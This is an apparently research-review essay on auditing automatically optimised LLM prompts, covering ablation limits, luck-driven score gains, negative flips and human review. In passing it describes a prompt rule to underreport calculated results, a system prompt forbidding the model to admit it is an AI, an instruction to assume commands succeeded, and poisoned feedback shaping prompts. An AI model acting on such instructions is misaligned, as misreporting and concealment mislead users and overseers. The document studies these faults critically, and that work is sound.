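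They then replaced the reference answers with wrong ones. In GPQA, for example, they told the optimiser model that the next option in the list was correct. They compared right and wrong reference answers for both versions and for a shortcut that rewrote the prompt in one step. Wrong reference answers did not significantly lower test accuracy in any of these 12 comparisons.

The strength of the evidence from this null result depends on statistical power, the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations, the power was 0.79 in each comparison of the simple version and 0.12 in each comparison of the validated version. If wrong answers had done that much harm in all four comparisons on a task, the chance of detecting it at least once would have been 0.96.

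Severe harm in the simple version is therefore unlikely, but moderate harm could have gone undetected. The validated comparisons are very weak evidence, which matters because GEPA and SkillOpt also choose prompts using a development set. In an exploratory test, accuracy on the arithmetic task with the three-step method fell when wrong answers were also put into the selection questions.

Leaving out the reference answers had a clearer effect, lowering accuracy on Web of Lies in the simple version but not on the other two tasks. Melcer and colleagues think the optimiser mostly learns general habits, such as writing out the reasoning, answering concisely enough to stay within the length limit and not giving up, and rarely learns from a particular question. In another test, the model revised its prompt without seeing any examples. This raised accuracy on GPQA and the arithmetic task, although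 feedback from examples usually did better.

A new instruction may appear right after a mistake and raise the score without containing any lesson from that mistake. The researchers used one model, found large differences between runs, and expect that their results may need checking on later models.

### A false instruction that raised accuracy

Melcer and colleagues also analysed one prompt that did especially well on Web of Lies. In these puzzles, characters accuse each other of lying or vouch for each other, and the model has to work out whether each of three characters tells the truth. Occasionally the statements don't show whether a character is truthful, and the right answer for that character is "unknown".

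The prompt had eight sections. The researchers tested it with each section removed and with each section alone, five times each, and found that the third section affected accuracy. That section forbids the model from accepting "unknown" prematurely and claims that the puzzles always have definite answers.

That claim is false, but it helps because the model answers "unknown" far too often. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 5 puzzles in 100 have no definite answer and the model answers "unknown" to 30, including those 5. If the rule stops it from ever answering "unknown", it loses 5 correct answers. If it persists and solves 15 of the other 25, accuracy still rises by 10 points, even though the model is now wrong about every puzzle with no definite answer. Melcer and colleagues call this "prevalence hacking", since the prompt lowers accuracy on the rare answer while raising it on the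 common ones.

They traced the claim to a batch in which the model had answered "unknown" to everything. In this run, a second model, the critic, judged the answers without seeing the correct ones. Its critique of one puzzle stated that all three characters told the truth, though one character's status was undetermined. The next stage of feedback included the correct point that the model gave up too easily, but also the claim that such puzzles have definite answers. An early version of the prompt told the model to avoid concluding "unknown" prematurely. Two rounds later, the rule was longer and included "ALWAYS", "NEVER" and "CRITICAL".

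When the optimiser model saw the true answers, it usually wrote a gentler and more accurate instruction, such as to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". The task model often followed this only partly, gave up early and scored lower. So a score gain isn't evidence that an instruction is true. Scoring the undetermined cases separately could reveal the falsehood even to someone who didn't know the puzzles well enough to spot it by reading. An auditor who relied on the ablation alone would keep section three.

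Another weakness of the ablation is that removing section three left the same false claim in two other places in the prompt. Section seven states that the characters in the question always have a determinable status, and a closing reminder repeats that the puzzles always have definite answers. The test therefore measured what section three adds to those repetitions. Measuring the effect of the claim itself would require removing all three statements together.

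The prompt came from a validated run, so the false instruction had also passed a gate. In a follow-up on the same puzzles, the gate brought a significant improvement when the optimiser drafted five prompts per batch, but not when it drafted one. The benefit seemed to come mainly from having more drafts to choose from, and much less from blocking bad ones.

Even this limited ablation took about 35 million tokens, worth roughly $330 at the prices the researchers quote, or about $20 for each of the 16 shortened prompts. At that rate, testing all 256 combinations of the eight sections would cost about $5,000, and testing all combinations of twenty sections would cost more than $20 million.

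### Phrases that go with lower scores

If ablating one prompt thoroughly takes too much compute, an inspector might instead study many prompts to learn which kinds of instruction tend to help. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, collected records from MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA, covering five models and 11 benchmarks. They compared each prompt with the next version and recorded the change in accuracy. The main analysis used 2,095 such pairs from MIPROv2.

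Optimisers don't insert phrases at random, so the researchers weighted the pairs to balance the circumstances they could measure, including the length of the earlier prompt and how much room it left for improvement. They searched the inserted text for certain kinds of phrase and had GPT-4o rate each prompt on features such as clarity. Four associations survived correction for the number of tests:

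| Change to the prompt | Tasks | Difference in accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted general reminders, such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Inserted requests to be brief or simple, or to avoid something | Logic | −8.3 points |
| Added redundant or irrelevant material | Sequential tasks | −6.0 points |
| Added encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential tasks | +6.2 points |

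The second result makes intuitive sense, since a model told to be brief may skip steps it needs. The result also appeared in both logic benchmarks. The first result depends mostly on one of the two mathematics benchmarks. The unweighted difference was 27.7 points on MultiArith, based on 64 insertions, and 1.9 points on GSM8K, based on 14. Both sequential results come from a single benchmark, in which the model joins the last letters of several words. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes all four findings as covering at least two benchmarks per group.

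Gong and Wen stress that these are associations. An optimiser may add "make sure to" when a prompt is already doing badly, in which case the phrase would be a result of the poor performance, not its cause. Optimisers also tend to change several things at once, so a phrase may be linked to a drop in score that another change caused. The weighting can't correct for unrecorded factors.

The label "step-by-step reasoning" can mislead because it may cover both an optimiser's vague reminder to reason and a structured instruction, which needn't have the same effect. Phrases about step-by-step reasoning were associated with lower scores in mathematics, though not significantly after correction. But when the researchers gave a small Qwen model a structured instruction to reason and mark its final answer, its accuracy on 25 GSM8K questions rose from 28% to 60%.

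Even a perfect version of this study would give an average over many prompts. In the worked example, adding rule A raises the score by 3.5 points on average, but its effect in any one prompt is either −5 or +12. An inspector could use the averages to decide which lines to test first, but not to approve or delete a line.

### Optimising a prompt in segments

Another approach is to make the prompt easier to take apart while the optimiser is writing it. Kulin, Zhuravlev and colleagues (2026), in *From Monolithic to Modular*, divide the prompt into four segments: the model's role, the context, the tasks and the output format. Their optimiser, SAPO, repeats these steps:

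1. It runs the prompt on 150 training examples and selects the five best and five worst results.
2. A language model reads those results and labels each segment strong or weak, with recommendations for the weak ones.
3. It drafts five new prompts, with instructions to preserve the strong segments and revise mainly the weak ones.
4. The program tests the drafts on 100 other examples and keeps the best if it beats the current prompt. If drafts tie, it takes the one with the fewest changes.

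Across five datasets, SAPO averaged 0.828 with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.772 for GEPA, the best of the other optimisers. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it averaged 0.819, compared with 0.779 for the next-best optimiser. Both task models are old. Kulin and colleagues also did not run the same optimiser without segments, so we can't tell from these results how much of SAPO's advantage comes from using them.

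They did test the finished prompts by removing the role or output format, or restoring the original wording of the tasks or context. The table gives the resulting changes in points out of 100.

| Dataset | No role | Original tasks | Original context | No output format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a text) | +2.1 | −6.4 | 0.0 | −2.8 |
| TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | −7.4 | −3.9 | −1.6 | −8.4 |
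| XSum (summaries) | −1.0 | −8.1 | +0.1 | −3.3 |
| CommonGen (sentences from given words) | −0.2 | −5.5 | −0.1 | −5.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −8.0 | −28.0 | 0.0 | +2.1 |

The rewritten tasks clearly contributed most on average. But the bottom row is more useful to someone approving the GSM8K prompt, because it shows that removing the output format slightly improved the score. SAPO accepts or rejects a whole prompt, so it can accept a segment that lowers the score along with one that raises it. Kulin and colleagues give no margins of error for these tests, so the improvement without the output format may also be due to chance.

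SAPO labels segments as strong based on a language model's guesses after reading ten examples, and the program never removes a segment to check. The researchers also changed only one segment at a time in their tests, so they can't tell whether, for instance, the new task wording needs the new output format. Testing every combination would have taken only 16 prompts, since there are four segments with two versions each.

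### Lines that seem to do nothing

Rules A and B in the worked example each look important when an inspector removes them, but redundant rules can look unimportant. Suppose two sentences express the same rule in different words, and the score is 60 without them and 70 with either or both. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so the inspector might conclude that neither matters and delete both, which would lower the score by 10 points.

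Optimised prompts are so repetitive that removing one passage can leave the score unchanged even when the idea in it matters. GEPA's prompt for document search includes its central idea at least six times. Removing any one of those passages would probably not change the score, because the others would remain.

In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed the components of a prompt one at a time. Most of the resulting score changes were within the normal variation between runs, and they concluded that no single instruction strongly determined the outcome. That conclusion is fair, but the test doesn't show whether several components could be removed together without affecting the outcome.

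An instruction can also have no effect until another one is removed. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a prompt that tells a model to calculate how long a job will take, convert the units, and report a smaller number than it calculated. When the researchers removed the instruction to report a smaller number, all five sampled answers stayed the same. When they kept it and removed the request to convert units, four answers were 60 and one was 30, which they attribute to the instruction to underreport. An auditor who relied on the first test would have dismissed an instruction to misreport results.

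*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) analyses how a model combines parts of its input and finds that some of these combinations change with the prompt even when the output doesn't.

A rule may matter only in situations that the test questions don't cover. Suppose a medical assistant's prompt tells it to recommend an ambulance for chest pain. If no test question mentions chest pain, removing the rule won't change the score, however important the rule is. Removing a rule about privacy or format won't change the score either if the scoring function doesn't measure whether answers follow it. Before deleting a rule because its removal had no effect, an inspector needs to work out what it is for and test it on cases where it should apply.

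### Testing groups, pairs and shorter prompts

Ablation can still be useful despite these problems. An inspector can choose larger units, as Kulin and colleagues do. *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) likewise uses a fixed set of sections and improves each one separately. *Local Prompt Optimization* (2025) has a model mark the passages responsible for errors and edits only those. Both approaches make it easier to see what changed, and fewer units mean fewer combinations to test. But an edit to one section can still change the effect of another, so the whole prompt needs testing after each edit.

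A claim that an inspector wants to test can also be spread across several fixed sections, as the false claim that the puzzles have definite answers was. She may do better to group sentences by meaning and remove a whole group at once. If the score falls when she removes every statement of that claim, she has some evidence that the claim was raising the score.

Testing pairs is practical too. Twenty rules have 190 pairs, so an inspector needs 211 versions of the prompt: the full text, 20 with one rule removed and 190 with two removed. She then compares the loss from removing two rules together with the sum of their separate losses. For the redundant sentences, the separate losses are zero and the joint loss is 10. For rules A and B, the separate losses add up to 27 and the joint loss is 10. If the joint loss differs from the sum, the rules interact, provided the test set is large enough to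 distinguish the difference from chance. Removing pairs won't expose an idea repeated six times, because four copies always remain.

Shapley values can take larger combinations into account. *Adaptive Prompting* (2025) calculates them for prompting techniques, and also calculates values for pairs that show which techniques reinforce or duplicate each other. The exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of parts grows. *SalaMAnder* (2025), which studies worked reasoning in mathematics, reduces the computation by treating each mathematical expression as one part and sampling combinations at random. An inspector could do the same with groups of rules, though a random sample may miss a harmful combination that occurs in only a few subsets.

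Shortening the prompt, as Biddulph and Carroll did, reduces the number of combinations. GRACE, the optimiser in *No Loss, No Gain*, shortens the prompt when the search gets stuck, after five rejected edits in a row. The optimiser model merges repetitive instructions and replaces narrow ones with general advice. The program then continues the search from this shorter prompt, without the usual requirement that it score higher.

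In one run, the task was to decide whether a statement follows from a passage. The score rose from 89.3% to 94.6% in three edits. The program then rejected two drafts with more detailed rules about conditionals and opinions, which scored 92.9% and 91.1%. A much shorter version scored 94.6% again, and a later expansion of it reached 96.4%. All these scores are multiples of 1/56, so the validation set probably had 56 questions, and the rejected drafts got only one or two fewer right than the 94.6% versions. That difference is too small to show that the extra detail did harm, but the prompt could evidently reach 94.6% on those questions without it.

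A prompt shortened to five rules has 32 combinations of rules kept or removed, and an inspector could test them all. She would have to approve the shortened prompt as a new text and also test it on unscored requirements and rare cases, because the cuts may have removed rules whose effects the score never measured.

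## What a rising score says about the finished text

The fifth premise is that the measured gain is real. Developers usually deploy an optimised prompt because its score went up, and the version history shows that the score rises from one accepted version to the next. Some of that increase may be luck. Even a gain that holds up on new questions may come from something other than the guidance the text appears to contain.

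### A rough search with a smooth record

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, built an optimiser that starts each rewrite from the previous one, even if the score has just fallen, so its logs show every step. In one run, GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether courtroom statements were hearsay, and GPT-5 rewrote its prompt three times. On 25 development examples, the score went from 68% to 44%, then to 72% and 80%. A record of the best score so far would omit the drop to 44%. An optimiser that rejects every drop might never have found the last two prompts, because the second rewrite started from the version that scored 44%. On 49 test questions, the final prompt scored 69.4%, slightly below the initial prompt's 71.4%.

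Scores fall during a search partly because most rewrites make the prompt worse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this by scoring every candidate on 600 questions that the search never used. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as TREC, which involves sorting questions into 50 types. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the task and model, and the average rewrite made the prompt worse in every setting. Rewrites by stronger models were hardly better. An inspector therefore has some reason to be more suspicious of late additions than of the first expansion.

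Measurement error makes the path rougher still. With 25 development examples, one changed answer moves the score by four points.

Scoring error can also produce a plateau. Suppose luck added five points to an accepted version's score. A later candidate that is really three points better will usually score lower, and the program will reject it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Their data are consistent with it, though they did not isolate it as the cause. A long run of rejections in a log is therefore weak evidence that the search had found the best text it could.

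### How large a gain luck can produce

Suppose an optimiser tests k candidates on the same n examples, and none of them is really better or worse than the initial prompt. Let σ be the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between a candidate's score and the initial prompt's. The average difference over n examples has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so each candidate's apparent gain is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero with that standard deviation. The optimiser keeps the largest of the k draws.

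For large t, the chance that a single draw lies more than t standard deviations above zero is roughly e^(−t²/2). Among k draws, about k × e^(−t²/2) will lie that high. The largest draw should be near the point where this number falls to one, which gives t = √(2 ln k). So

best apparent gain ≈ (σ/√n) × √(2 ln k)

Giummarra and colleagues applied this formula to a GEPA run on HotpotQA, with σ = 0.181, n = 100 and k = 9. The first factor is 0.181/10 = 0.0181 and the second is √(2 × 2.197) = 2.10, so luck alone could produce a gain of about 0.038, or 3.8 points out of 100. The development score rose by 1.3 points. On 500 held-out questions, the same measure fell by 0.8 points, which chance could explain.

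The formula rests on four assumptions:

- The average differences follow a bell curve, at least approximately.
- The candidates' errors are independent. Successive rewrites share much of their text, so nine candidates may amount to fewer than nine separate tries.
- No candidate differs from the initial prompt in true quality.
- The number of candidates is large. Hu and Tang point out that the approximation is too high for small k. With nine draws, the largest is on average 1.49 standard deviations above zero instead of 2.10, which gives 2.7 points.

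Giummarra and colleagues also simulated the same situation by centring the real differences on zero, randomly flipping their signs, and keeping the best of nine. The median gain was 2.6 points, and in one simulation in twenty the gain exceeded 4.6 points. They use the formula as a warning about small gains and advise against treating it as a threshold for accepting an edit.

The expected gain from luck depends more on the number of examples than on the number of candidates. Using four times as many examples halves it, while going from 9 candidates to 81 increases it by only 41%.

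A calculation by Hu and Tang shows that the error in an accepted gain is worse than this if most candidates are harmful. Suppose a rewrite lowers the true score by two points, and the development set's error has a standard deviation of two points. The program accepts the rewrite only if luck adds more than two points, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases luck adds about three points on average, so the log shows an average gain of about one point for an edit that really lowers the score by two.

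### Reported gains and real gains

Hu and Tang ran GEPA with development sets of different sizes and tested the winning prompts on their 600 unused questions. The table shows the runs with 16 development examples. The Banking77 task is to sort customers' messages to a bank. The runs in the last two rows started from a prompt GEPA had already optimised.

| Task | Starting prompt | Gain on 16 development examples | Gain on 600 held-out questions |
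|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | One sentence | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 | One sentence | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | One sentence | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| TREC | Already optimised | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Banking77 | Already optimised | 25.0 | 4.1 |

With 256 development examples, the two gains differed by at most three points in the runs that started from one sentence. Agrawal and colleagues used development sets of more than 16 examples in their main GEPA experiments, so the errors in the table are larger than most careful developers would see. Such errors can still account for a whole gain. *SPLICE* (2026) reports a run in which an optimiser raised the development score on a sentiment task from 54.0 to 59.9, while the test score went from 56.2 to 56.3.

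Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules for accepting edits, and none improved complete runs. One required a statistically significant improvement, another chose a candidate on half of the examples and confirmed it on the other half, and a third used earlier runs to estimate how often rewrites help. With 16 examples, the significance test rejected so many good edits that it lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement on TREC. A bigger development set always made the reported score more accurate, but it didn't always lead to a better prompt. GEPA's real gains did not grow with the size of the set, possibly because a small set leaves more of the budget for trying new prompts.

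### Giummarra and colleagues' eight searches

Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA and SkillOpt once each on two sets of questions with two task models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Both models ran on Apple computers, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the optimiser model. All searches started from one line of instructions. The researchers tested the resulting instructions on 500 questions from HotpotQA and 250 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500.

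| Questions | Task model | Optimiser | Development gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek | GEPA | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek | SkillOpt | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen | GEPA | 0 (kept the initial prompt) | 0 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen | SkillOpt | +15.6 | −3.2 |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek | GEPA | +6.0 | +5.6 |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek | SkillOpt | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen | GEPA | +5.1 | +7.6 |
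| MATH-500 | Qwen | SkillOpt | +6.0 | +3.6 |

The held-out figures measure word overlap with the reference answer on HotpotQA and exact matches on MATH-500. GEPA's development gains come from a combined score that also covers format and completed calls, so their sizes are not directly comparable with those of the held-out changes. The two SkillOpt losses on HotpotQA and the two GEPA gains on MATH-500 remained statistically significant after correction for eight tests.

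Both optimisers reported a gain of 6.0 points for DeepSeek on MATH-500, but only GEPA's held up. SkillOpt had tested 20 edits on 50 problems, and in the simulation luck alone produced a median gain of 6.2 points under those conditions. GEPA had fully tested three candidates on 100 problems. Under those conditions, the median gain from luck was 1.9 points, and one simulated gain in twenty exceeded 4.9. Someone who saw only "+6.0" in each version history could not have known which gain would hold up.

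Luck in picking the best candidate probably doesn't explain the largest reversal. With Qwen on HotpotQA, SkillOpt's one accepted edit raised the development score from 0.620 to 0.776. That gain of 15.6 points is about twice the 7.9 that the formula gave for the same optimiser with DeepSeek. The starting score is the odd figure. The one-line prompt scored 0.822 on the held-out questions, and the spread of those results suggests that a random sample of 100 questions should nearly always score within about seven points of that. The edited skill scored about the same on both sets, with 0.776 on the development questions and 0.789 on the held-out ones.

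Something seems to have lowered the model's score at the start of the search. The edited skill includes instructions not to deliberate at length and never to return an empty response, which suggests that the optimiser model had received many blank answers. If blanks were common in the search but rare in the final test, the edit fixed a problem that the deployed system did not have. An inspector would notice this only if the record included the initial prompt's scores on both the search set and the final test set.

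Each result comes from one search, and a repeat can end differently. The Qwen figures are from a second complete run. Giummarra and colleagues made it their main result after seeing both runs, because many calls had failed in the first. In that first run, SkillOpt wrote a different skill for HotpotQA, which scored only 0.3 points below the initial prompt.

### An edit that reads like good advice

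SkillOpt tried 20 edits for DeepSeek on HotpotQA and accepted one, which raised the development score by 0.8 points. In the simulation, luck alone produced a median gain of 5.9 points. The finished skill lowered the score on the held-out questions by 6.2 points.

Nothing in the skill looks harmful. Under its instructions, the model should include any phrase attached to a number in a passage, so that a town's population becomes "8,211 at the 2010 census". It should also keep the state or country after a city's name and give people and organisations their full names. Someone checking the skill for mistakes would probably approve of its emphasis on complete answers.

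The scoring rule explains how such advice can do damage. The scorer ignores articles and punctuation, so the census answer has four words. If the reference answer is just "8,211", one word in four matches, so precision is 1/4, recall is 1, and the score is 2 × (1/4 × 1) / (1/4 + 1) = 0.4 instead of 1. If the reference contains the whole phrase, the bare number gets 0.4 and the full phrase gets 1. Whether the advice helps or harms therefore depends on how often the reference answers include such phrases, and the skill contains no information about that.

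A user might well prefer the longer answer, so part of the loss may exist only by the benchmark's standard. But the share of answers that were neither blank nor longer than 120 characters also fell, from 97.2% to 86.8%. Giummarra and colleagues attribute the loss to the skill as a whole rather than to this one piece of advice, because GEPA's much longer prompt for the same task contains the same census example and scored only 0.6 points below the initial prompt.

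### Where the real gains came from

GEPA raised DeepSeek's score by 5.6 points on MATH-500 problems that the optimiser had not used. Giummarra and colleagues examined all 18 problems that the model got right only with the new prompt, and found none in which the prompt had corrected faulty mathematics. In 12 of them, the model had previously used up its limit of 4,096 tokens without giving a final answer. In the other six, its earlier answer had been mathematically correct but in the wrong format, such as 106 where the reference had 106 degrees.

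The audit suggests that the improvement came from the prompt's instructions to output only the boxed answer and to follow certain formats. A reader could easily credit the prompt's reminders about cylindrical coordinates, determinants and the area of a trapezium instead. The researchers had no equally detailed account of the 22 problems that the Qwen model newly solved.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came to a similar conclusion about other optimisers in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*. They ran each of six methods three times on each of four tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the task model. Each method had 20 training questions and tried about 100 prompts. On 100 held-out questions, 49% of the 72 runs scored lower than the model did without an optimised prompt.

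That average combines very different tasks. On HelpSteer2, where Haiku has to rate answers against a rubric and return the ratings as JSON, all six methods beat the baseline on average, and the best raised the score from 68.0 to 74.8. Haiku could write in that format but used ordinary prose unless a prompt told it otherwise. The other three tasks accept free text, which Haiku already wrote well. The best methods gained between 0.6 and 1.1 points on those tasks, and 12 of the 18 method averages were below the baseline. Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimisation helps when there is a format or structure that the model can produce but doesn't by default.

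This fits the MATH-500 audit, but one successful task is limited evidence for a general rule. With a second model, Amazon Nova Lite, only one of the six methods beat the baseline on HelpSteer2. The six methods did not include GEPA or SkillOpt, and 20 training questions is a small sample. Gong and Wen also take the patterns they found as evidence that failures are not purely random.

Zhang and colleagues recommend checking whether a task is worth optimising by writing 10 to 20 prompts, testing them on 20 held-out questions and going ahead if the best beats the baseline by more than two points. In their data, this test separated the successful task from the other three. But it picks the best of many candidates on very few questions, so the selection effect applies here too. If σ were 0.181, as in the GEPA example, the best of ten prompts with no real benefit would appear to gain about six points.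 The two-point threshold makes sense only if scores on single questions vary much less than that.

An inspector can test whether a gain comes mostly from the output format by writing the format rule in one or two sentences and comparing that prompt with the full document on fresh questions. If they score about the same, the developer can deploy the short prompt, and the inspector has far less text to approve.

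### Questions that get worse

An average score can rise while some right answers become wrong, as with the negative flips that Han and Kim counted. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used the term for pictures that an old image classifier recognised but a new version gets wrong, even though the new version may make fewer mistakes overall. They argued that such inconsistencies can matter as much in practice as the overall error rate.

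Optimised prompts also cause negative flips. The table combines GEPA results from Giummarra and colleagues with results from Mitra and Mahmud, who tested their optimiser on several public benchmarks.

| Task and model | Questions | Newly right | Newly wrong | Gain in accuracy (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 250 | 18 | 4 | 5.6 points (± 1.8) |
| MATH-500, Qwen3.8-27B | 250 | 22 | 3 | 7.6 (± 1.9) |
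| Removing private details, GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | 26.3 (± 7.1) |
| Exam questions in six subjects, GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | 2.0 (± 1.9) |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | 2.0 (± 7.4) |

The counts also give the standard error of the gain, shown in brackets. It is √((q − Δ²)/n), where q is the share of questions whose result changed, Δ is the gain and n is the number of questions. On the exam questions, 54 results changed for a net improvement of eight, so the gain is barely larger than its standard error.

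The text of the hearsay prompt makes the result look more solid than it is. GPT-5 replaced a one-sentence task description with a six-step procedure that reads like a student's legal checklist. The steps are to check whether there is a statement, whether someone made it out of court and what it is supposed to prove, and then to deal with exceptions. The new prompt raised accuracy on the 25 development examples from 76% to 96%, but on the test it changed 13 answers for a net gain of only one correct answer.

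Some of these flips happen even when the prompt stays the same. Mitra and Mahmud found that results can change when the same model answers the same questions again under an unchanged prompt. An inspector therefore needs a repeat run as a baseline before attributing every new error to the revised prompt. Changes to the model can also cause flips. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study in which Ma and colleagues examined updates to commercial models that detect toxic comments. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, some previously correct answers became wrong.

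In a small experiment on the hearsay task, Mitra and Mahmud gave the optimiser model feedback on which examples its last edit had fixed and which it had broken. The number of changed results per round fell from 5.2 to 3.1, while the net gain stayed about the same. The steadier edits did not prevent a loss of test accuracy, which dropped by more than five points with or without the feedback.

### What a version history should record

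GEPA saves enough of its state for Hu and Tang to have worked out exactly which prompt it would have returned at any earlier point. For an auditor to judge the gain, the developer would have to hand over these records with the finished text:

- **Every candidate, including the rejected ones**, with its parent and its score. This shows how rough the search was and whether the winner stood out or narrowly beat several rivals.
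- **The number of tries and the number of development examples.** With the spread of the score differences, these are enough to estimate how much gain luck could have produced.
- **The result on each question** before and after optimisation, with a repeat run of the initial prompt. The auditor can then read the questions that broke and see whether they have something in common, such as one kind of customer or one type of request.
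- **The initial prompt's score on every set.** A large difference between the development set and the held-out set, as in the Qwen run, suggests that the two measurements took place under different conditions.
- **A held-out result with its standard error**, from questions that nobody used to choose between prompts.

Providing per-question results takes almost no extra work, because the program has to score each answer anyway. Testing on held-out questions takes more. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average exaggeration in runs with 16 development examples, and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as many of the gains developers report, and confirming an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

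The record should also state how often anyone tested prompts on the held-out set. If a developer reruns the search after a disappointing result and keeps whichever prompt does better on the same held-out questions, those questions have become a second development set, and the selection effect applies to them too.

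## Whether people can find a bad instruction

Even with a complete record of the search, an inspector has to notice which instructions are bad, and the sixth premise is that she will do so in the time available. An instruction is bad here if it makes the deployed system do something that the people responsible for the system would reject if they understood the effect.

A reader checking a prompt for bad instructions can miss a bad one or flag a good one. Suppose a prompt has 40 instructions, two of them bad, and she catches 70% of bad instructions and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. On average she flags 1.4 bad instructions and 3.8 good ones, so nearly three in four of her flags are wrong. If she catches each bad instruction independently, she finds both only about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). A more suspicious reader would miss fewer bad instructions but flag more good ones, so a claim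 that readers catch 90% of bad instructions means little without the rate of false alarms.

### Why some bad instructions are hard to see

Some instructions are openly bad, and a reader needs no special knowledge to object to them. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined the system prompts of commercial AI products and found one containing the instruction "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant."

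Other instructions are bad only in combination. A shop's chatbot might have one rule to accept any valid discount code and another, two pages later, to answer every question about current discounts in full. If the list of discounts includes the staff code, any customer can ask for it and use it. Each rule is reasonable on its own, so a reader who judges them one at a time will approve both.

Whether an instruction is good can also depend on facts the reader doesn't have. Lin and colleagues found a prompt that tells the model to "assume the terminal executed the command successfully and proceed" when a command produces no visible output, and they classed this instruction as problematic. It could be a sensible workaround if the product often fails to display the output of commands that worked, but if that rarely happens, the instruction hides failures.

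This lack of knowledge is likely to be common with optimised prompts, because the optimiser model bases them on transcripts and scores that the reader hasn't seen. To judge SkillOpt's advice about complete answers on HotpotQA, for example, a reader would have to know how the reference answers were written. The prompts may also draw on knowledge of the subject that the reader lacks. Someone who doesn't write proofs in Lean can't tell whether a warning about complex numbers is correct, and may flag good advice because it looks strange.

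Access to the transcripts would help the inspector with facts about the task, and a subject expert could help with the rest. If the optimiser model has knowledge that no available expert has, the inspector has to rely on tests of the results. She may also have information that the model lacks, such as what the company has promised its customers or which laws apply. Her reading is most valuable for finding instructions that conflict with those promises or laws, because the score often doesn't cover such faults.

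Bad instructions aren't always accidents, because corrupted feedback can influence what an optimiser writes, as Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*

### What happens when people read prompts

A search found no studies that counted the faults people missed when they looked for them in optimised prompts. The task that the sixth premise describes therefore has no measured error rate, and the nearest evidence comes from studies of other tasks.

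*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) did have people read prompts from an automatic optimiser. The 16 participants, mostly graduate students, each wanted a filter for YouTube comments. Each filter was a prompt that tells a language model which comments to catch. Each participant labelled 200 comments, and the automatic optimiser, ProTeGi, wrote one filter from 20 of those labels. The researchers' own optimiser wrote another. It groups mistakes by apparent cause, keeps rules about what to catch separate from rules about what to leave alone, and adds or edits individual rules instead of rewriting the whole prompt.

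Participants found the two initial filters about equally easy to understand. They then refined the second one over three rounds by choosing which mistakes to fix or editing its description, while ProTeGi ran for three rounds from the same starting point without their input. Participants rated the changes they had steered as easier to understand and more effective than ProTeGi's. But on 100 comments kept for testing, the two final filters were almost equally accurate, at 63.8% and 63.0%.

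The participants had read both prompts and looked at the filters' decisions, yet they believed one filter was better when the test showed hardly any difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the steered filter may have fixed the mistakes people cared about most, or that people favoured it because they had worked on it. Nobody asked the participants to find faults. They were better placed than most auditors, since each was the final authority on what the filter should do.

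People may misjudge even prompts they wrote themselves. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot, then predict how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy, sycophancy and toxicity. For 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse, the predictions differed systematically from the measured values.

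But the researchers scored each trait from the internal activations of a Llama model with three billion parameters after it had read the prompt, not from the chatbot's behaviour. When they checked the scores using prompts written to show a trait at five levels, the requested level explained between 73% and 90% of the variation in the score for five traits, but only 34% for hallucination. Shorter prompts also tended to get more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. The researchers also had to convert people's 0-to-10 ratings to the scale of the activation scores, which could create some of the differences. It's therefore unclear how much of the disagreement between people and this measure is human error.

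Half of the participants saw a chart of the scores before they talked to their chatbot. The chart increased their trust in the model but did not change how often they revised their prompts. A tool that helps people inspect instructions could likewise make them more confident without making them check more carefully.

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) tests whether people apply a machine-written criterion the way a model does. Fifteen crowd workers received a description of an objective, a scoring rubric and some examples, and then scored a model's responses. Across 400 judgements, their scores correlated at 0.497 with a language model's scores, so one set accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other (0.497² ≈ 0.25). Some workers may have been careless, but the result is a reason not to assume that a person and a model will apply the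 same written rule in the same way.

### An audit of 88 system prompts

Lin and colleagues show what a careful audit of prompt text involves. They took the prompts of 88 products from public collections of leaked or disclosed prompts and judged individual passages, usually single sentences. Each passage could count as protective or problematic for users under eight headings, including privacy, truthfulness and manipulation. The audit had three rounds:

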